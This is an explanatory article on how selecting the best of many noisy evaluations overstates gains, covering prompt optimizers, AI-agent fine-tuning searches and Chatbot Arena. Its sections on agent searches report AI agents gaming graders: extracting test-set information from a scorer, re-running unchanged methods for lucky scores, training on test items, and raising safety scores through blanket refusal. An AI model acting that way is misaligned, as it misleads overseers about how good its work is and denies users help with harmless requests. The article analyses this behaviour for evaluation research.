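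None of the alternative rules beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points behind and select-then-confirm 1.6 points behind, and neither difference was statistically significant. McNemar's test ended 7.4 and 12.3 points behind on TREC. It adopted only 3 new instructions in 32 runs, while greedy acceptance adopted 69, 19 of them harmful. McNemar's test avoided that harm but also missed the large early gains.

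The Bayesian rule did beat greedy acceptance on single decisions with fresh items, by 0.77 points per decision. A developer who picks one winner from one sweep makes that kind of decision, so a cautious rule may work better there than it did in these loops.

### Two prompt optimizers

Hu and Tang repeated the measurement on GEPA and MIPROv2, two widely used programs that search for better prompts. GEPA has a language model analyze failures and write improved instructions, then returns the version that scores best on a validation set. MIPROv2 writes a fixed pool of instructions at the start, then searches among them. The GEPA results below are for a budget of 1,000 scored answers.

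| Optimizer and task | Validation items | Reported gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 256 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
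| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GEPA's real gain barely depended on the number of validation items. A small validation set makes each score less reliable, but it also lets GEPA try many more instructions within the same budget. With 2,250 scored answers, GEPA collected 91 candidates using 16 items and only 9 using 256, and the results were about equally good. MIPROv2 has no such trade-off, because its pool is fixed, and on TREC the larger validation set doubled its real gain. A sweep planned in advance is more like MIPROv2, because once a developer has finished 64 runs, more test items can only improve the choice among them.

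The optimizer results also test the bell-curve formula for the winner's measurement noise, m × e²/s. For MIPROv2, the formula predicted that the reported gains in the four cases above would be too high by 9.0, 0.9, 7.7 and 1.9 points, in table order. They were too high by 5.5, 0.7, 6.6 and 2.4 points. For GEPA, where the overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction. The formula doesn't account for the way GEPA builds new candidates from earlier winners on the same items. It is therefore a fair guide for a fixed set of candidates but probably predicts too little overstatement for an adaptive search.

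### Reporting the real gain

Hu and Tang corrected most of the overstatement with a small audit that scored the original and final instructions on 64 items that had played no part in selection. In loops with 16 selection items, this took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of the loop's budget. The loops' own reports were too high by 10.8 points on average. The audit removed that bias and reduced the typical (root-mean-square) error of a single report from 15.5 points to 5.7.

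That is still about as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points. An audit of 128 items reduced the error to 4.4. An audit costs a developer almost nothing compared with training the runs, so there is little reason to keep it small. If the starting model and the final winner get different marks on 20% of items, the standard error of the measured gain is 5.6 points with 64 items and 2.2 with 400.

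Hu and Tang also tried shrinking the reported gains using only the loops' own records, which requires no extra evaluations. This removed nearly all of the bias on average, but errors in individual settings ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points.

SIREN, the repeated-splitting method that Zhang and colleagues propose in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, splits the fresh items in half ten times. Each time, it uses one half to give every shortlisted candidate a weight, instead of picking one winner, and the other half to measure the candidates' weighted average performance. It then calculates a margin of error by repeatedly giving the items random weights, which accounts for luck in both weighting the candidates and measuring their performance.

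Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on prompts for mathematics and law questions, with 11 open models and two search methods. The winner's own score, which is what is usually reported, was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value on average, while SIREN's estimate stayed within 0.2 points of it. In one set of 44 comparisons, the winner's score was right 21 times about whether the tuned prompt beat the default, and SIREN was right 42 times.

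Those figures favor SIREN because the reference value is based on SIREN's own way of choosing. At the setting used in the main experiments, a candidate that scores 35% gets only 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 25%. The reference is therefore close to the plain average of the shortlist, so a winner that really is better than average will exceed it. Another method in the same study gives a fairer comparison. It picks a single winner on half of the items, measures it on the other half and averages over ten splits. Its estimates were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than the winner's own score, and that gap is a better guide to how much of the score came from reusing the items. A developer who will release the top-scoring run should use this method, or set SIREN to put nearly all the weight on the top candidate. Zhang and colleagues warn that margins of error are less reliable for a single winner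 when candidates are nearly tied. In a simulation, intervals meant to be right 95% of the time were right 89.8% of the time.

### A search that picked the wrong data transformations

Shrestha, Timofte and Ignatov (2026) come closer to a real sweep in *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search*, because they trained a neural network for every candidate. They searched for ways to alter training images, such as cropping or recolouring, that would make an image classifier more accurate. To save time, they trained each classifier for one epoch and used its accuracy as the selection score. They then retrained the ten best candidates from each search method from scratch for 20 epochs.

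The brute-force method tried 6,000 random combinations from a fixed list of operations. The other methods had language models write the transformation code, producing 10 candidates each, or 270 if the researchers had also fine-tuned the language model on earlier results. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with a ResNet classifier, the best results were:

| Search method | Candidates | Best accuracy after 1 epoch | Best accuracy after 20 epochs |
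|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 6,000 | 61.2% | 81.2% |
| OlympicCoder | 10 | 47.1% | 87.3% |
| OlympicCoder, fine-tuned | 270 | 59.0% | 86.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 10 | 51.4% | 81.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, fine-tuned | 270 | 59.7% | 88.8% |

Brute force had the highest average selection score of the five methods and the lowest average final accuracy among retrained candidates. Across all 43 retrained candidates, the correlation between selection score and final accuracy was −0.02. The correlation was also close to zero on CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs. On SVHN, a set of images of house numbers, it was 0.76, and the methods ranked in nearly the same order on both measures.

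The likely reason is that strong transformations slow learning at first but improve results later. A standard policy called TrivialAugment reached 46.7% after one epoch, compared with 58.3% for unaltered images, but after 20 epochs it led by 80.4% to 76.6%. A one-epoch score is biased against such transformations, and repeating the test wouldn't reveal the problem. When the researchers scored all 6,000 brute-force candidates with a second type of network, the two sets of one-epoch scores had a correlation of 0.85, even though the selection score was useless for predicting the final result.

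Shrestha and colleagues argue that picking the top few of thousands of candidates favors those the score overrates most. This fits the theory, but their experiment doesn't establish it. The brute-force search could only use operations from its list, while the language models could write any code, so the brute-force candidates may have been worse to begin with. Retraining a random sample of them would have distinguished the two explanations, but the researchers acknowledge they didn't do this. They also trained each candidate with only one seed.

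Of these findings, the mismatch between short and full training matters most for fine-tuning. Developers who screen recipes with short trial runs or early checkpoints rely on early results to predict final ones, and on CIFAR-10 that prediction failed even though the scores looked reliable. A developer can test the prediction by training a random sample of recipes in full and comparing their final ranking with their short-run ranking. A dozen recipes could reveal a strong relationship but not a moderate one, since an observed correlation of zero would have a 95% interval of about −0.57 to 0.57.

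## Records of real searches: research agents, recipe optimizers and a public leaderboard

Several groups have published records of searches in which people or AI agents trained many models, scored them and kept the best. These searches are closer to ordinary practice than the controlled experiments are, but they are harder to interpret. The searchers wanted a good model and had little reason to spend compute on measuring selection. None of them trained a comparison sweep and kept a random model from it, so the records can show whether a winner did well on another test but seldom how much better it was than an ordinary candidate.

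### Agents with unlimited access to the score

Nine AI agents at Anthropic carried out the search that Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026). Their task was to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion, and both had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

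(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours. Wen and colleagues don't say how many models the agents trained, but each fine-tuning run took less than two hours.

The grader was a server that held the correct labels for the test set. Agents could submit predictions for scoring as many times as they wanted. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned the test set into a validation set, which is used to choose between models. The 0.97 is therefore the top score from that selection, and some of it may be luck.

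In the most extreme case, an agent tried many random seeds, kept the model with the best score, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated this. Every round selected on the same test items, so luck could build up along with quality. Some agents also extracted information about the test set from the scorer.

Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was severe, such as about ten over hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tactics. A mild limit should also do little because the top score grows slowly with the number of candidates. Cutting 1,000 independent candidates to 100 lowers the winner's expected lead over the average candidate only from 3.24 standard deviations to 2.51.

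Agents that chose their own research directions soon converged on a few approaches. When the researchers gave each agent a different direction, the approaches stayed varied, the score rose faster and the final result was better. This is consistent with near-duplicates adding little to the effective number of candidates, but the assigned directions may simply have included better ideas.

Wen and colleagues checked two of the agents' methods on new datasets, one of mathematics answers and one of computer programs. The top-scoring method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programs, apparently because it relied on the strong model's initial predictions, which were worse there. The researchers allowed tuning of the methods' settings on the new datasets, which is a further round of selection, so these results may also slightly overstate how well the methods work.

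Testing on new items doesn't always expose a method that exploits patterns in the data. In the mathematics dataset, for example, the most common answer to a problem was often the correct one. Wen and colleagues found that methods using such patterns also did well on separate test problems with a different distribution, so they used only the chat dataset for the main search.

They also tried one of the best methods, which had scored 0.78 in the search, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they extracted the base model's preferences poorly, since they tried only one simple way to do it.

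We can't tell from this disappointing result how much of the 0.97 was luck, because the method, the model and the data were all different. A more direct check would be to retrain the top-scoring method with new seeds and score it once on new chat comparisons.

### A search over 1,601 training methods

The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues used one set of tests to choose the winning methods and a separate test for the final result. Teams of five agents worked on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the data a model processes). Each method trained an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents proposed 1,601 methods, and the winner for each failure was the best of roughly 150.

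The score combined three to five benchmarks for each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. A model that improves from 60% to 80% has closed half of the gap. They took the geometric mean of these results, which is low if any benchmark improves only a little and zero if any fails to improve. For example, closing 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 5% on another gives an arithmetic mean of 42.5% but a geometric mean of 20%.

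The geometric mean makes it harder to win by exploiting one flawed benchmark, but it also makes luck on the weakest benchmark more important. The winning method for sycophancy closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another. Its overall score of 26% implies about 8% on the third. An extra point on that weakest benchmark would raise the overall score by about 1.1 points, compared with 0.13 for an extra point on the strongest.

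Each kind of test had a different role:

- The hill-climbing benchmarks ranked the methods. Agents knew the names of these benchmarks and saw their scores, but not the test items.
- The held-out benchmark tested the same failure in a new setting, and the agents never learned of it. The researchers also used it to choose among the leading methods for the later tests, so it was no longer independent for those methods.
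- Petri, a program in which one AI model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour and a judge model scores the result, provided the final test. The researchers selected nothing on its scores in the main experiments.

The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they did better than the untrained model under Petri for almost every failure and conversation length. But Petri's judge is a language model too, so testing with Petri might not reveal a bias that its judge shares with the benchmarks' judges.

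Chen and colleagues warn that the winning scores are biased upwards because each is the highest of a set of noisy evaluations. A rough calculation suggests how large this bias could be. The benchmarks average about 200 items, so if two typical methods get different marks on 20% of them, the noise in one benchmark score has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. If the untrained model scores 50%, this is 4.5% of the gap, or about 2.2% after averaging over four benchmarks.

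If all 150 methods were equally good, the winner would then score about 6 points too high. This is small compared with the winning score of 82% for deception, but it could be a substantial part of the 26% for sycophancy. The geometric mean can also make the noise larger than this estimate when one benchmark has improved much less than the others.

### How much the winner gained over an ordinary method

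For two failures, Chen and colleagues also used Petri to test lower-ranked methods, which comes close to the missing comparison. They ranked the methods that had passed the check on general ability and had a positive benchmark score. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer:

| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method at the 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
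| Method at the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The middle-ranked method was about as safe as the winner in both cases. Linear interpolation between these results suggests that a randomly chosen method would score about 6.0 on deception and 3.4 on prompt injection, achieving about four-fifths of the winner's improvement over the untrained model.

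The estimate rests on only four methods per failure, and the deception scores have margins of error of about 0.6. Chen and colleagues list several possible reasons for the flattening. The benchmarks may stop measuring anything that Petri detects, or the small models may be close to the safest behaviour they can learn in 30 minutes of training. The benefit may also keep growing, but too slowly for this test to show. Even a method picked at random from this search reflects the grader's influence, because agents designed later methods after seeing earlier scores.

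In a separate search on sycophancy, agents could train only methods that a judge model rated sufficiently surprising. The winner had a higher benchmark score than the winner of the ordinary search, but it did worse under Petri and was barely better than the untrained model. Choosing between the two winners by benchmark score would have selected the less safe model.

The same bias affects the comparison with people. Twenty-eight researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But people contributed only about four ideas per failure. If the quality of human and agent methods followed the same bell curve, the best of 150 would beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the researchers had no chance to revise their ideas.

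A rising best score isn't strong evidence that the agents were learning, either. On average, the searches reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the time. Random draws from a bell curve centred on no improvement would do much the same, since the best of the first 37 draws is on average about 80% as high as the best of 150. When agents could no longer see one another's results, the best sycophancy score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, which suggests learning. But the researchers ran each version only once, and repeated searches varied by more than that difference.

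### Re-running a model for a lucky score

A monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of these cases, the agent re-ran an unchanged method, hoping that noise would raise its score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, keeping the best of ten scores for the same model raises its reported score by about 3 points on average.

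Only one of the flagged methods reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked well. None became a reported winner. A developer can remove the incentive by averaging all of a model's scores instead of keeping the highest. Averaging wouldn't stop an agent from training the same recipe with many seeds, because each seed produces a different model.

### Searches that used one benchmark

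Chen and colleagues also ran searches that used a single benchmark as the grader. A team working on prompt injection found a method that closed 70.9% of the gap on its benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method widened the gap by 11.9% and closed 2.0% of it, respectively.

The researchers had retrained this winner before testing it, so its large gain was not just due to a lucky score or seed. The problem was grader bias, because the training had a repeatable effect on one benchmark that didn't carry over to the others.

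A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave the same result. Three teams of eight agents trained 453 methods in total, with each team using a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. When the researchers tested each team's winner on refusal benchmarks that the team hadn't used, the average change was within 3 percentage points of zero.

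Many methods raised their scores by refusing more of everything. On HarmBench, the methods that failed a separate check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, while those that passed closed 28.6%. At least one method left the model answering only 6% of harmless requests. Without the check, the search would have favoured the indiscriminate refusal that López-Ávila and colleagues found in models trained only on refusals.

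These experiments can't show whether the selected methods failed to generalize because of selection or because of how the agents designed them. The agents knew which benchmark they were working on and adapted their methods to it, so even a randomly chosen method might have failed. Showing that selection caused the failure would require testing ordinary methods from the same searches on the other benchmarks.

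### Winners that barely pass

The searches also show how a ranking can interact with a pass mark. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability, but with only 200 or 300 items per capability test, the check could detect only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winners became worse at following instructions. For five of the failures, the drop was 9.5 to 12 points, close to the limit.

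The pattern was clearer in two week-long searches on larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Here Petri was the grader and scored ten kinds of bad behaviour together. The agents submitted several hundred candidates, and the researchers rejected any that refused harmless requests significantly more often than the original model.

| | 32-billion model | 72-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates scored | 340 | 227 |
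| Candidates that passed every check | 267 | 137 |
| Winner's safety score | 21.6 | 38.7 |
| Highest score among rejected candidates | 48.0 | 54.4 |
| Highest allowed lower limit for excessive refusal | 1.024 | 1.005 |
| Winner's lower limit for excessive refusal | 1.024 | 1.004 |

The lower limit is the bottom of the 95% confidence interval, on a scale from 1 to 10. Both winners were right at the pass mark for excessive refusal, and every rejected candidate with a higher safety score than the winner had failed this check. When refusing more raises a candidate's score, ranking by that score favors candidates close to the pass mark. Because the refusal score is noisy, the top-ranked candidate may actually refuse too much and have passed by luck.

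A developer can reduce this risk by retesting the winner on new harmless requests. A stricter pass mark would also leave a margin for error, but the winner would have a somewhat lower safety score.

### A production model without a second audit

In another search, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. The agent tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours, again with Petri as the grader. The best solution used about 2,400 examples and scored 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

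The published scores for the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models come from repeated audits, but Chen and colleagues report no second audit of the winning solution for the Opus 4.8 checkpoint. If the noise in one audit score had a standard deviation of 2 points and all 50 solutions were equally good, the winner's score would be about 4.5 points too high on average. The true gap to the released model could then be closer to 11 or 12 points than to 7.

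That illustrates the possible error, since the size of the noise is assumed. A second audit would correct for the noise, and another grader or human reviewers could check for bias in Petri's judge. Testing a few randomly chosen solutions in the same way would also show how much choosing among the 50 had helped.

### Recipe searches with fewer than twenty trials

Many searches are much smaller. Liu and colleagues (October 2026) built a system in which a language model proposes fine-tuning recipes and a statistical model picks which one to train next. Each trial trains and scores one recipe. The four main searches covered six benchmarks in mathematics, programming, tool use, science and health, and each search had 20 hours on one GPU.

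During the search, the system used half of each benchmark's items, except for the health benchmark, where it used 50 out of 245. The researchers then scored the winner on the complete benchmarks:

| Agent and size of trained model | Trials | Score during search | Final score | Approximate score on new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 1.7 billion | 16 | 45.3 | 45.3 | 45.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 4 billion | 9 | 54.0 | 53.8 | 53.6 |
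| GPT-5.4, 1.7 billion | 17 | 40.9 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| GPT-5.4, 4 billion | 8 | 48.3 | 47.5 | 46.7 |

The final test included the items used in the search, which hides part of any drop in score. The last column excludes those items, assuming they made up half of every benchmark. Under that assumption, the winners scored an average of 0.4 points lower on new items than during the search.

The theory would predict a small drop. If the recipes' scores had a standard deviation of 5 points and the noise had a standard deviation of 1.5, the winner's expected excess from noise would be about 0.6 points with eight trials and 0.8 with sixteen. These standard deviations are only plausible guesses. Four searches are too few to show whether the excess grows with the number of trials, and the largest drop came from the smallest search.

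The final test used the same benchmarks and the same judge model for health questions, so it couldn't detect grader bias. The average also hid some poor results. The winner of the 16-trial search answered only 16.1% of GPQA's four-choice questions correctly, below the 25% expected from random guessing, but good scores on other benchmarks made up for it. A geometric mean of improvements, like the one in Chen and colleagues' study, would have penalized the recipe more for such a weak result.

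Liu and colleagues took their evaluation setup from Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), who created *PostTrainBench* to measure how well AI agents can fine-tune models. Each agent gets ten hours on one GPU to improve one of four small models on one of seven benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 typically wrote three to eight or more versions of its training script per task. It had the best overall score, 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the developers' own instruction-tuned versions.

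Scores varied widely between repeated attempts. On GSM8K, Opus 4.6 averaged 41.0% over three attempts, with a standard deviation of 19.3 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of three attempts would average about 16 points higher than a single attempt.

Selection could also favour cheating. A judge model flagged Opus 4.6 for contamination, such as training on test items, 12 times in 84 attempts. Rank and colleagues replaced the scores of flagged attempts with those of the untrained model, but a developer who kept the highest-scoring model might have chosen a contaminated one. Because the final evaluation covered only the submitted models, it doesn't show how much the agents gained by choosing among earlier versions of their models.

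### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots on a public leaderboard. Users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the site estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses. The judges are people, but the arithmetic of choosing the highest score is the same as with an automated judge, and the candidates are whole models.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies tested many private model variants on the public leaderboard before a release and could choose to publish only the score of the one they preferred. They identified 27 variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Meta's total was 43 when the separate leaderboard for image tasks was included. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also has models on the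 leaderboard.

In a simulation with an average score of 1200, testing 20 variants raised the expected best score by about 50 points. On the usual Elo scale, a 50-point lead gives a model a 57% chance of winning each comparison. A summary box in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants. The two figures can't both describe the same simulation, because the expected best score from 10 variants can't be higher than from 20.

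Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model to the real leaderboard. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the leaderboard's operator, LMArena, welcomed the feedback and said it planned improvements, but disputed several of the claims. In the version on Arena's website, the operator points out that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap. It also says that any company may submit as many public and private variants as capacity allows, and that larger laboratories naturally submit more.

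The operator is right that the gap between the copies is ordinary noise. The intervals extend about 21 points in each direction, which suggests a standard error of about 11 points if they are 95% intervals. Two identical models would then differ by about 12 points on average. But the winner's curse applies even when the intervals overlap. A company that published only the higher of the two scores would overstate the model's strength by about 6 points on average, or by about 22 points if it published only the highest score from 27 identical copies.

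Noise probably explains only a small part of the simulated 50-point gain. If the scores followed a bell curve, a gain of 50 points from 20 variants would imply a standard deviation of about 27 points. With a standard error of 11 points, noise would account for about 8 of the 50 points. The remaining 42 would reflect real differences in how much voters like the variants and should persist when new people vote.

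Those 42 points are a real improvement only if voters prefer better models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the operators defended testing before release as a legitimate way to find the variant users like best. That argument is reasonable for a developer who mainly wants to please users, but weaker for one who wants accurate or safe answers, since voters may prefer a confident mistake to a careful refusal.

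Private testing also gives companies data. When Singh and colleagues submitted three variants instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, raising the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a related automated benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%. A company that trains on the prompts from its private tests could therefore gain more than it would from selection alone.

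The scores of Meta's private variants are not public, so outsiders can't calculate how much Meta gained by choosing among them. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every variant's score and limiting how many private variants each company can test at a time, for example to three. Testing three variants in a single batch instead of 27 would cut the winner's expected lead over the average variant by more than half. A company could still test many batches in a row, so publishing all the scores would be the stronger protection.
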